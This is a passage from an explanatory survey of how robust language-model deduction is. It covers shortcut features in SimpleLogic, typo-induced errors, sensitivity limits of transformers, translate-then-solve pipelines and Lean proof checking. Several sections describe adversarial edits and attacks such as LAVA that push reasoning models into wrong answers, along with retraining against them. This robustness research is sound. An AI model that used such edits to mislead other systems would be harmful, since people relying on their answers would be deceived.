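### Training finds a different solution

To see what BERT learns from examples, Zhang and colleagues wrote two programs that generate SimpleLogic problems. The *rule-priority* program picks facts and rules at random, then computes the label by forward chaining. The *label-priority* program first decides at random which statements will be true, then picks facts and rules consistent with that choice. Both programs can produce any SimpleLogic problem, but with different frequencies. Each generated 560,000 problems for training and testing.

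| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

Forward chaining would score 100% on every test set, but BERT came close only when the same program generated the training and test problems. Training BERT on a mixture of problems from both programs didn't fix this. That model scored 95.6% on new six-step problems from the mixture but 55.2% on six-step problems from a variant of the label-priority set in which conclusions had more alternative proofs.

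The model trained on rule-priority problems solved those needing up to two steps almost perfectly in both tests, but did worse on longer ones. This resembles the shallow search that Gaskell and colleagues suspected in the models LAVA attacked.

### Counting rules instead of applying them

Zhang and colleagues trace the failure to *statistical features*, which are simple measurements of a problem that predict its label. One is the number of rules. By monotonicity, extra rules can only add conclusions, so a random query is more likely to follow from a larger set of rules. Among rule-priority problems, the answer was True for 49.9% of those with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. A model could therefore do well on the 80-rule problems by always answering True.

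The number of facts predicts the label in the same way. A less obvious feature is the average number of statements per sentence, which Zhang and colleagues call the *branching factor*. The lamp theory has two facts with one statement each and four rules with nine statements in total, so its branching factor is 11/6, or about 1.8. A higher value means rules have more conditions, which makes a random query less likely to follow.

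To test whether BERT was using the number of rules to predict answers, the researchers discarded problems until True and False were equally common at every number of rules up to 80. On problems requiring six reasoning steps, the original model's accuracy was 95.5% on the ordinary rule-priority set and 88.3% on the balanced set. The same program generated both sets, so the drop is good evidence that the model had been relying on the number of rules.

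A new model trained on balanced problems also did better on the label-priority set, scoring 68.1% at six steps instead of 57.3%. But rule counting accounts for only part of the failure, because the new model scored 97.0% on rule-priority problems, leaving a gap of 29 points, compared with 38 before.

Removing several features this way quickly becomes impractical. Suppose a share p of the problems with some feature are True. To balance them, we can keep all the False ones and an equal number of True ones, which is 2(1 − p) of the total. We therefore have to generate about 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many problems as we want to keep. The more features we combine, the closer p gets to 1:

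| Rule-priority problems with | Share that are True | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
| 15 facts and a branching factor of 2.65–2.75 | 97.5% | 20 times |
| 15 facts, that branching factor and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

These figures are minimums, because each covers only one combination of values and other combinations may be more lopsided. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody could find and remove all such features.

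However, we can neutralize any feature of the premises alone without discarding as many problems. If every set of premises comes with as many true queries as false ones, the number of facts or rules does not help predict the label. This does not neutralize features that connect the query to the premises, such as how many rules mention the query.

### What remains after balancing

Sanyal and colleagues balanced their data in this way when they retrained RoBERTa-large without any Unknown problems, but the model still did about 15% worse on the edited problems in ROBUSTLR than on ordinary ones. They conclude that statistical features cannot be the only cause of these failures.

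This rules out the features that Zhang and colleagues measured, since counts of facts and rules could not help the model during training. But the training set still left room for other spurious features, contrary to what Sanyal and colleagues write. When every answer is True or False, a model can often answer correctly by finding the rule that mentions the query and checking whether it contains a "not", without checking the rule's conditions.

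Contraposition would expose this shortcut. If the premises include "Charlie is tall" and "If Erin is not kind, then Charlie is not tall", it follows that Erin is kind, but the premises mention Erin only in the clause "Erin is not kind". The retrained model's lowest score, 0.72, was on contraposition. That score again includes the original problems, so if the model got nearly all of those right, it solved only about 16% of the contraposed versions, while guessing would have solved half. A score this far below chance suggests that the model was following a misleading cue, though the experiment doesn't show which one.

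All of this evidence comes from BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on problems from a single generator. Current chat models are trained on far more varied text, so they are unlikely to have learned the link between rule counts and labels in one dataset. They may have learned other shortcuts, as Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested for the kiwi problem, but neither balancing experiment included a chat model.

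### Misspelled words and attention

Unlike forward chaining, a language model can often work out what a misspelled word was meant to be, but the misspelling still changes the model's input. A common word is usually a single token, whereas a misspelling such as "meltde" breaks into several unusual fragments.

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues studied how these fragments affect attention. They misspelled a tenth of the words in each question, either by replacing a letter with its neighbor on the keyboard or by swapping two adjacent letters. As a control, they inserted fillers such as "um". They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, using three random seeds. The datasets cover reading comprehension, everyday physics, choosing how a passage continues, and school arithmetic (GSM8K),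 but not logic tasks in the strict sense.

Arithmetic suffered most:

| Model | Original | Neighboring key | Swapped letters | Fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.8% | 51.8% | 42.0% | 70.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.7% | 27.6% | 20.1% | 37.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4% | 72.9% | 58.6% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 84.5% | 70.6% | 56.9% | 84.0% |

The fillers made prompts longer but did little harm, so length doesn't explain the losses.

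Zhu and colleagues then measured how much attention went to the misspelled fragments. When they swapped letters in a tenth of the words, the fragments' share of attention, averaged over the datasets, ranged from 10% in Llama to 31% in Qwen. This share was often larger than the fragments' share of the prompt. They call this *attention diversion*.

The amount of attention diverted to the fragments does not predict how much the score drops. Less of Llama's attention went to the fragments in arithmetic problems than in reading questions, yet swapping letters lowered its score by 28 points in arithmetic and 8 in reading.

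Two experiments tested whether diverted attention causes errors. In the first, Zhu and colleagues reduced Llama's attention to unusual tokens. Accuracy fell by up to 31 points on GSM8K, whereas it should have risen if that attention were useless. The model seems to need these tokens to reconstruct the intended words.

The second experiment tested each model on 100 arithmetic problems, in both the original and the misspelled version. The attention pattern, the numbers representing the tokens, or both were then transplanted from the original run into the misspelled one. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each transplant recovered. A negative value means accuracy fell further, and an asterisk marks results whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

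| Transplanted from the original | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | −41%* | −25% | −59%* | −164%* |
| Tokens only | +56%* | +25% | −27% | +21% |
| Both | +71%* | +54%* | +45%* | −50% |

Correcting the attention alone made three of the models significantly worse. Zhu and colleagues explain that attending to the right place doesn't help if the word there is still corrupted. The transplant might also cause errors of its own by putting the network into a state that no real prompt would produce. The estimates are also imprecise. Llama's 71%, for example, has an interval from 41% to 103%. Still, the results count against the idea that misspellings do harm only by drawing attention away from other words.

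### When the typo changes a number

The best predictor of an error was whether a misspelling changed a number. Among arithmetic problems that the models had originally solved, swapped letters led to a wrong answer 77% of the time if they changed a number and 33% of the time otherwise. With this controlled for, the amount of diverted attention no longer predicted errors.

Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that misspellings do the most harm when they affect information that appears only once. But if a swap turns 48 apples into 84, the correct answer changes, and the experiment counts the new answer as wrong. As with HotFlip and TextFooler, keeping the old label inflates the number of failures, so the arithmetic losses in the first table are probably too high. The 33% rate is a better guide to the effect of misspelled words, and it is still substantial.

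They also tested GPT-5.4, with 100 questions per dataset. Neighboring-key typos lowered its average accuracy by 9.3 points with reasoning off and 14.7 points at high effort. In Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, Romanou and colleagues found that reasoning slightly reduced the harm from typos. Changed numbers may explain some of GPT-5.4's losses, but the gap between its results with and without reasoning was largest on choosing how a passage continues, where numbers rarely matter. Typos lowered accuracy on that task by 6 points without reasoning and 23 points with it.

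For GPT-5.4, the researchers could measure only the answers, because OpenAI does not give access to the model's attention weights. All the evidence about attention therefore comes from the four smaller models.

### How much can one symbol matter?

Attention averages over the symbols in the input, which limits how far a single symbol can move the output. If a network spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 symbols, each gets a thousandth of the weight. Attention can also concentrate on a few symbols, but as long as the scores that determine it stay within a fixed range, no symbol's weight can exceed some constant divided by the length of the input.

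Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that changing one of n symbols changes a transformer's output by at most C/n, where C depends on the network's parameters but not on n. The result excludes changes to the last symbol, where the network produces its answer.

The bound matters most for tasks in which every symbol can reverse the answer. The standard example is PARITY, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. Hahn points out that nested negation has the same structure. Each "it is not the case that" reverses the claim after it, so the result depends on whether the number of negations is odd or even. On a long enough input, two strings that differ in one symbol get almost the same output, so the network can't assign high probability to the correct answer for both.

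A network can give the right answer with little confidence. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) wrote out parameters for a two-layer transformer that solves PARITY for strings of any length, and confirmed that it made no errors on strings of up to 1,000 symbols. But for strings of length 100, it assigns the correct answer a probability of at most 0.50005.

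They also showed that *layer normalization* can restore confidence. This standard component divides the numbers at each position by √(variance + ε). If ε is zero, layer normalization can magnify a tiny difference as much as necessary, and Hahn's bound no longer applies. In practice, programmers set ε slightly above zero to avoid dividing by zero, which caps the magnification.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that the C/n bound holds again with such an ε. The bound then rules out far more than PARITY. For example, no fixed transformer of the kind they study can report the first symbol of a string with a fixed margin of confidence at every length. Yet they also found that transformers reliably learn this task at moderate lengths. C can be very large, and if it were 10,000, the bound would not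 limit what a transformer can do on an input of 1,000 symbols.

### Why training misses sensitive solutions

Chiang and Cholak built a transformer that solves PARITY but could not train one to do so. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, offer an explanation based on *average sensitivity*, the number of symbols that would each reverse the correct answer if changed alone, averaged over all inputs. For inputs of length n, it is n for PARITY, 1 for reporting the first symbol, and roughly √n for deciding whether 1s are in the majority.

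Hahn and Rofin proved that if sensitivity grows in proportion to input length, the solution is so fragile that, on long enough inputs, even a tiny random change to the parameters substantially changes the outputs. Training adjusts parameters gradually, so it is unlikely to land on such an isolated solution and stay there. When Hahn and Rofin trained small transformers on strings of 4 to 30 symbols, the solutions for PARITY became more fragile as the strings got longer, while those for less sensitive tasks stayed stable.

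In another experiment, they trained transformers on some of the 1,024 possible ten-symbol strings, labeled by a random function. The networks' labels for the remaining strings were less sensitive to input changes than the true function's. Kövér and colleagues found a similar bias toward low sensitivity in untrained networks with random parameters.

Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) show in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that a one-layer transformer cannot compute PARITY, because its average sensitivity grows only about as fast as √n. Two layers can be enough under special assumptions, and four are enough with ordinary attention and no layer normalization. This doesn't conflict with Kövér and colleagues' result, because Kozachinskiy and colleagues count an answer as correct no matter how small its margin.

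A bias toward low sensitivity could help explain why models keep their answer after a deletion that should change it. But most deduction is much less sensitive than PARITY. In Clark and colleagues' deletion test, a true query came with about 19 sentences, and on average only 3.5 of them would have changed the answer if deleted. The theory does not predict that such a task would be especially hard to learn.

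Low sensitivity does not explain why models change their answers so easily, either. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites work by Vasudeva and colleagues in which less sensitive networks tended to be more robust. A model with a bias toward low sensitivity should, if anything, change its answer less often after a harmless edit. However, Hahn's bound covers a change to only one symbol. Shuffling the premises changes the symbol at nearly every position, and many small effects can add up to a large one.

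### Writing out the steps

A chain of thought can turn one very sensitive question into many easy ones. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, a model can write down after each symbol whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even: odd, odd, even, odd. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the current symbol, so its sensitivity doesn't grow with the length of the string. Hahn and Rofin proved this for every task that a machine with a fixed set of states can perform by reading its input once. When they trained a transformer to write such steps for PARITY, its solutions remained stable for strings of about 300 symbols.

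To derive that the lamp is lit, a model needs only the lamp rule and the facts about the switch and the battery, no matter how many other premises there are. But it still has to find those three sentences, which can get harder as the input grows. Chiang and Cholak found that trained transformers could fail on longer strings even when the answer depended only on the first symbol. Multiplying the attention scores by the logarithm of the string's length fixed this.

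Some results from current models fit this account. In Gu and Chen's test, reasoning greatly improved GPT-5.4's handling of stacked negations, a small case of PARITY. But the test questions contained only a few negations, while the theorems concern very long inputs. The experiments behind the theory also used small transformers trained on strings of 0s and 1s. Hahn and Rofin analyzed networks in which every position can attend to every other, whereas a chat model's tokens can attend only to earlier ones. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether that difference changes the limits.

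## Does handing the deduction to a solver remove the weakness?

A language model can make mistakes when a deduction is long or some rules are irrelevant, while a solver handles both easily. Translate-then-solve systems therefore use the language model only to turn the text into formulas. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) includes a few worked examples in the prompt to show the model how to write the formulas, and it uses a different solver for each type of problem: a logic-programming engine for simple rules, the theorem prover Prover9 for first-order logic, Z3 for puzzles from the American law school admission test, and a constraint solver for putting objects in order.

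If the solver rejects the formulas as ungrammatical, the model can use the error message to revise them. If they still don't run, Logic-LM answers by chain of thought. A large part of its scores can therefore come from ordinary language-model reasoning. On the law school puzzles, only 32.6% of GPT-4's first translations ran, so about two thirds of the answers came from chain of thought.

*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses Prover9 for every problem and has no fallback. The language model translates each problem ten times, Prover9 solves every translation it can parse, and LINC returns the most common answer.

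Handing the deduction to a solver worked very well on templated text. With GPT-3.5 as the translator, LINC scored 96.4% on ProofWriter and was nearly perfect at every proof length. The same model with a chain of thought did no better than guessing once a proof needed two or more steps. On the human-written problems in FOLIO, GPT-4 scored 72.5% with LINC and 75.3% with a chain of thought, a difference that was not statistically significant.

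### One sentence, two translations

An example from Olausson and colleagues shows how the solver can fail without making a mistake. One premise is the rule "When a person reads a book, that person gains knowledge", which the model translated as

∀x ∀y (Person(x) ∧ Reads(x, y) ∧ Book(y) → Gains(x, Knowledge)).

The other premise is that Harry read the book "Walden", and the query is whether Harry gains knowledge. Here are two ways to translate the sentence about Harry:

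| Translation | Conditions of the rule that hold | Prover9's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person(Harry), Book(Walden), Reads(Harry, Walden) | All three | True |
| Reads(Harry, Walden) | Only the one about reading | Uncertain |

The model wrote the shorter version. Olausson and colleagues blame the missing Person(Harry), which the text only implies. But the printed formulas also lack Book(Walden), which is explicit in the sentence, so adding Person(Harry) alone would not have been enough.

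The model can also lose information when it names a predicate. In another problem, it combined three facts about a man into one formula, NaziGermanPolitician(HeinrichSchmidt). Prover9 could not conclude that he was German, because a theorem prover treats NaziGermanPolitician and German as unrelated predicates.

Errors like these usually remove information, so they push the answer toward Uncertain. LINC with GPT-4 answered Uncertain on 57% of the FOLIO problems, compared with 41% for chain of thought. When LINC answered True or False, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for chain of thought.

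The remaining errors were in syntax. Prover9 could not read 38% of the translations by StarCoder+, a small open model, 24% of those by GPT-3.5 and 13% of those by GPT-4. Most of these failures occurred because the model had used one name in incompatible ways, such as Summer(July4) in one formula and Loves(Alex, Summer) in another.

Taking ten translations helps with occasional errors, but not with an error that most of them share. If GPT-4's syntax errors occurred independently in 13% of translations, all ten translations of a problem would fail about once in 700 million problems (0.13¹⁰). But about 2% of LINC's predictions on FOLIO were errors, so some problems must be much harder to translate than others.

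### Swapped nouns

A translate-then-solve system should handle implausible content well, because swapping nouns changes only the names in the formulas. Bansal and colleagues tested this by running LINC on the 81 pairs of original and implausible problems described earlier. The table shows how many percentage points each method gained or lost on the implausible versions.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | LINC | LINC's accuracy |
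|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −40.7 | −25.9 | −3.7 | 60.5% → 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −38.3 | −19.8 | −4.9 | 60.5% → 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −18.5 | −1.2 | 0.0 | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | −17.3 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 69.1% → 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −11.1 | +1.2 | +3.7 | 70.4% → 74.1% |

These differences are recalculated from the paper's accuracies, because several of the printed differences don't match them. For example, the paper gives Llama's loss on direct answers as 29.63 points, but Llama's accuracy fell from 86.42% to 48.15%, a loss of 38.27 points.

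LINC's accuracy always changed by less than five points, but it was low. Chain of thought was more accurate with every model on both versions. With Gemma and the two Qwen models, chain of thought was also about as stable as LINC, and it scored 16 to 23 points higher on the implausible problems. LINC was much more stable only with Mistral and Llama.

Some of LINC's stability may also come from making the same mistake on both versions of a problem. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a translation that uses both "Dog" and "CuteDog" without a rule connecting them. Prover9 then answers Uncertain, and it would do the same if the nouns were "Cat" and "CuteCat". Two matching wrong answers like these count toward invariance but not toward robust correctness.

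None of LINC's changes was statistically significant, but with only 81 problems, that is weak evidence of robustness. If LINC had lost 15 correct answers and gained 6 new ones, its accuracy would have fallen by 11 points, yet an exact version of the test Bansal and colleagues used would give p = 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

They also tried to improve the translations by having the model explain each formula before writing it. On the 204 problems in FOLIO's validation set, this raised accuracy by 1 to 10 points, depending on the model, but all five models were still more accurate with ordinary chain of thought.

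### Added sentences and negated premises

The solver route did much worse in another experiment. Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, used LogicBench, a set of yes/no questions about everyday situations that covers nine inference rules. They put irrelevant sentences of three kinds in front of the premises:

- facts from Wikipedia, such as the distance between two towns
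- premises from FOLIO, such as "All dresses are clothes"
- tautologies, such as "True is not false"

The experiments covered GPT-4o-mini and six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On the formal route, the model translated each problem into formal logic once, and the theorem prover Vampire tried to prove the query. Added sentences left the average accuracy of direct answers and chain of thought almost unchanged, at 73% to 74%, but lowered the formal route's accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points.

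In a separate test, they inserted a "not" into a premise, which changed the correct answer and usually made the premise implausible ("All men are immortal"). Average accuracy fell by 12 to 13 points with and without the prover. GPT-4o-mini's results on the formal route show that the two kinds of edit cause different problems:

| Version | Translations that the parser accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
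| Original | 98% | 84% |
| Wikipedia sentences added | 96% | 82% |
| Tautologies added | 87% | 79% |
| FOLIO sentences added | 74% | 73% |
| Premise negated | 99% | 64% |

Added sentences mainly caused syntax errors. Hoppe and colleagues suggest that the models skipped most of the Wikipedia facts but tried to translate sentences that looked like logic. The tautologies caused errors because the required notation has no symbols for "true" and "false", so models made some up. The parser accepted only 41% of Gemma 2 9B's translations of the original problems, and 4% when FOLIO sentences were added.

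The size of the loss depends on how the experiment scores a translation that won't parse. Hoppe and colleagues replaced it with a random "true" or "false" to keep the comparison between methods clean. Gemma's 52% accuracy with the FOLIO sentences therefore came almost entirely from random answers. GPT-4o-mini got 80% right when its translation parsed, and it scored 81% with chain of thought on the same set. If it had used chain of thought for the 26% of problems whose translations didn't parse, as Logic-LM would, it would have scored about 80% overall instead of 73%.

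With a negated premise, nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's translations parsed, so the lower accuracy must come from *meaning errors*, where the formulas are grammatical but don't match the text. Hoppe and colleagues infer that the models often fail to translate the added "not" correctly. GPT-4o-mini lost 20 points on the negated problems when it used ordinary logical symbols, but only 12 when it used TPTP, a notation designed for theorem provers, even though the notation doesn't affect what follows from the premises.

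However, the loss of 12 to 13 points probably overstates the effect of negation, because the two test sets have different proportions of "yes" and "no" answers. The correct answer is "no" for 340 of the 520 original questions, about 65%, but for only half of the 160 negated ones. A method that gets 90% of the "no" questions and 50% of the "yes" questions right would score 76% on the original set and 70% on the negated set, even if negation had no effect. The formal route is likely to lean toward "no", since Vampire cannot prove a query when the translation has lost a premise.

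Some of the labels may also be wrong. According to the paper's printed rule for one type of problem, "p or not q" and "not p" together imply q, when they imply "not q". This may be only a misprint.

### Why error messages don't help much

Hoppe and colleagues gave models the parser's error messages, which can show exactly where a formula is ungrammatical, and allowed up to three revisions. With FOLIO sentences added, detailed messages raised the parse rate of Llama 3.1 70B's translations from 70% to 88%. Accuracy stayed at 73%, so the repaired translations can't have been right much more often than the coin flips they replaced.

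Pan and colleagues had seen the same thing with GPT-4 on FOLIO. With revision, 85.8% of translations ran, up from 79.9%, but accuracy on those that ran went from 80.4% to 79.9%. They explain that error messages help make a formula syntactically valid but don't guarantee a correct translation. The example about Harry would produce no error message, because Reads(Harry, Walden) is grammatical.

Hoppe and colleagues also tried warnings about translations that are grammatical but suspicious, such as a query that mentions something absent from the premises. Such a warning could catch the unconnected German(x) in the example about Heinrich Schmidt. The warnings did not reliably raise accuracy either.

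### Why the two experiments disagree

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the solver route is more robust than direct answering, while Hoppe and colleagues find it less robust to added sentences. Both results make sense given what each edit requires of the translator.

| Edit | What the translator has to do | What the solver has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Swap nouns | Write the same formulas with other names | The same deduction |
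| Add an irrelevant sentence | Translate it or leave it out | Ignore an extra formula |
| Negate a premise | Notice the "not" and put it in the right place | A different deduction |

The solver's part is easy in every row. Swapping nouns leaves the translation task almost unchanged, but it hurts direct answering because the model's knowledge now suggests the wrong answer. Adding an irrelevant sentence gives the translator something new to get wrong, and a single bad formula can make the parser reject the whole problem, whereas a model that answers directly can ignore the sentence.

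The scoring widened the gap. LINC made ten attempts at a readable translation, and Bansal and colleagues left unreadable ones out of the vote unless all ten failed. Hoppe and colleagues allowed only one translation and flipped a coin if it failed. The two papers also used different datasets and mostly different models, and neither tested the other's edits, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

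Newer models translate better, but the contrast between templated and human-written text remains. *Prove What You Can* reran LINC with five models, including GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.3. On ProofWriter, LINC averaged 96.4%, compared with 87.0% for chain of thought. On FOLIO, LINC averaged 78.0%, compared with 80.9% for chain of thought.

*Prove What You Can* proposes a method that makes a bad formula less damaging. The language model first writes a proof in English and lists which premises each step uses. It then translates each step separately, and Prover9 checks whether the step follows from the premises listed for it. If the model's own verdict is Uncertain, Prover9 tries to prove or disprove the query from the original premises plus the steps that passed. This corrected 326 answers and made 19 correct ones wrong. On ProverQA, it added 13.8 points to average accuracy. All the problems were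 in their original wording, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method withstands edits.

### Comparing several translations

Another way to catch meaning errors is to translate the same text more than once. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a tool that does this, called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against a company's rules, such as those on parental leave. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, several language models translate the text into logic. DevPath's *automated reasoning checks*, a page from an online course, explains that the models work independently and that the confidence score depends on how much they agree. Customers choose how high the score must be, and the system lists any claims it could not translate.

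AWS translates the company's formal rules back into ordinary language so that someone who doesn't know logic can review them. Back-translation is good at exposing wrong formulas but less good at exposing missing ones. For example, Reads(Harry, Walden) would come back as "Harry read Walden", which looks fine unless the reader also checks what the rule about books requires.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". A later AWS announcement, *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, specifies that the figure applies to unambiguous translations. The figure therefore excludes the cases where translation is hardest, and a customer would also need to know how common those cases are.

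Solvers can help compare translations, because two formulas may look different but mean the same thing. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system that uses an SMT solver to test whether different translations of a requirement are equivalent. If the translations keep differing in meaning, the sentence probably has more than one plausible reading, and the system asks for clarification by showing a situation in which the readings differ. For the earlier sentence about the lamp with mains power and a battery, that situation could be when the battery is charged and the switch is down.

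*NeuroSTAR* (2026) uses such differences to steer several language models toward a single formula. It translates requirements about the order of events, such as traffic rules, and reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on two strictly filtered datasets. Before testing, its developers removed 48.43% of the benchmark data because it was ambiguous or inconsistent. The remaining problems were therefore much clearer than the original collection, and independent translators are most likely to agree on clear sentences.

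Agreement between translators is also weaker evidence when they are language models, because they learn from similar text and can misread a sentence in the same way. If two translators each made errors on 10% of sentences independently, both would be wrong on only 1%. Shared misreadings would raise that figure, and may explain why the expert audit of LLMEval-Logic found so many errors in translations that agreed.

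### When the model writes the proof

A language model can also do the deduction itself, provided that it writes a formal proof for a separate program to check. The best-known checker is Lean, a language for writing mathematics whose kernel, a small program, verifies every step. The formal proof resembles a solver's proof certificate, except that a neural network searches for it. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) points out that the search can use any method without endangering soundness, because the verifier checks each proposal.

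The checker has to be a symbolic program for this to work. *Position* (2026) warns that if a neural network judges the proof, soundness becomes probabilistic. Such a judge could be open to the same attacks as any other language-model reasoner, whereas Lean's kernel rejects invalid steps regardless of wording.

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI used this arrangement to prove VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s. The theorem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. Their formulas are the same except that the determinant has some minus signs. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute a determinant grows only polynomially with the size of the table. The new proofs show that this is not true of the permanent. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*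 (张, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proof, the paper and the Lean version.

Anthropic's Lean version is about 73,000 lines long and OpenAI's is about 440,000, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Readers can trust the steps without reading every line, because Lean would reject the proof if any step were invalid. Aaronson writes that this certifies the proofs well beyond what mathematicians normally demand of a journal paper.

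Lean cannot tell whether the theorem it has checked is the one that people had in mind. There are two ways to misstate this theorem, with very different consequences:

- *Too strong.* The proofs exclude number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0. There, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A version that included these systems would be false, and Lean would reject any attempt to prove it.
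- *Too weak.* Suppose the definition of a calculation allowed addition but left out multiplication. The theorem would then be true for a trivial reason, since nobody can compute a permanent by addition alone. Lean would accept a short proof of it, and VP ≠ VNP would still be open.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes the second kind of error as a theorem that is "true and off target". Finding it takes a person who understands the mathematics, but that person has to read only the statement and the definitions it relies on. A tool called Comparator makes this easier. As Vozpópuli reports of another AI-assisted proof, it checks that the theorem in the finished proof matches a short specification that people have reviewed, and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms.

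Checking that the translation preserves meaning matters just as much when the proofs are short. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean and tells the students whether each step is correct. In its evaluation, experts reviewed 137 proofs and judged separately whether the translation preserved what the student wrote and whether the verdict was right. A single score would hide the cases where a bad translation happened to produce the right verdict.

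A formal proof therefore gives the most protection when the statement is short and the proof is long, as with VP ≠ VNP. In most logic tasks, the statement is long and the proof is short. The proof that Harry gains knowledge takes one step, but every premise is part of the statement, so a person would have to compare each formula with the text. An attack that rewords the premises targets the translation from text to formulas, which Lean cannot check.

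## Can training make a neural reasoner robust?

A solver can make the deduction more robust, but not the language model's reading of the text. Training the model could improve both. It clearly helps with the kinds of edit included in the training, as it did for RoBERTa against LogicAttack, but it is harder to show that it also helps with edits the model has not trained on.

### Retraining on attacks

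Gaskell and colleagues collected LAVA's attacks on a RuleTaker model, then trained the model further on a mix of ordinary problems and correctly labeled attacks.

| Model | Accuracy on LAVA's attacks: before → after | Accuracy on ordinary problems: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 71.4% → 96.9% | 99.3% → 99.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 69.9% → 94.9% | 97.9% → 98.6% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 47.5% → 85.4% | 75.7% → 89.1% |

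Retraining did not make any of the models worse at ordinary problems. DistilRoBERTa, a compressed version of RoBERTa, scored 13 points higher on these problems after retraining. Some of that gain may come from having more training examples of any kind, since the experiment did not test the effect of adding more ordinary problems instead.

The 96.9% is weak evidence that the retrained model would resist new attacks. Gaskell and colleagues don't mention holding any attacks back from the training, so the model had probably already seen the test problems with their answers. They also don't report running new attacks on the retrained model. LAVA learns which edits fool the model it is trained against, so although the old attacks now succeed only 3.1% of the time, training LAVA against the new model could expose remaining weaknesses and raise that rate considerably.

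Even a new LAVA attack would make only three kinds of edit, so it could not test whether the model still confuses rules about everyone.

### One step at a time

Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, changed what the network has to produce. They used SimpleLogic, the dataset on which BERT had learned to rely on the number of rules, and compared a BERT classifier with two systems based on BART, a transformer of similar size that can write text. One of them, WP-BART, writes a whole proof followed by the answer. The other, SIP-BART, writes one step at a time:

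1. The network reads the query, rules and facts, and writes out a rule whose conditions are all among the facts.
2. An ordinary program adds the rule's conclusion to the facts and writes out the updated problem. If the rule doesn't apply, the program changes nothing and asks for another.
3. The network reads the updated problem as if it were new. It ends the process by writing "True" when the query is among the facts, or "False" when no rule is left to apply.

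This is forward chaining with a neural network choosing the rules. In the lamp theory, the network would pick the rule about the switch and the battery, and the program would add "The lamp is lit" to the facts. The table shows overall accuracy when the same program generated the training and test problems and when different programs did.

| Trained on | Tested on | BERT | WP-BART | SIP-BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
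| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 98.5% | 84.5% | 99.99% |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 84.7% | 75.2% | 99.99% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 98.6% | 93.9% | 99.98% |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 75.0% | 80.6% | 99.87% |

On six-step label-priority problems, the BERT model trained on rule-priority problems scored 50.0%, while the matching SIP-BART model got every one right. Counting the rules doesn't help SIP-BART choose which rule to apply next. Its task is also much the same at every step, however long the proof.

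WP-BART's results show that training on written proofs is not enough. After training on label-priority problems, it scored 76.5% on six-step rule-priority problems but correctly labeled only 3% of the true queries. Queries in deeper problems are more often false, and the model had apparently learned to answer False to deeper problems. The comparison somewhat favors SIP-BART, because splitting the proofs into steps produced almost four million training examples from 840,000 problems.

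Fewer than 1% of SIP-BART's proofs contained an error, and most of those still ended with the right answer. Enström and colleagues found four kinds:

- The network miscopied a rule, either by dropping a condition or by using a synonym, such as "courageous" for "fearless".
- It mistook a rule's conclusion for a fact when the rule was next to the facts in the input.
- It stopped with "True" after proving a synonym of the query, such as "adorable" instead of "cute".
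- It stopped with "False" while a rule was still left to apply.

The synonym errors probably come from BART's earlier training on ordinary text, where "courageous" and "fearless" are nearly interchangeable. The confusion between rules and facts suggests that position in the input still matters. Enström and colleagues propose shuffling the input during training, but leave testing this to later work.

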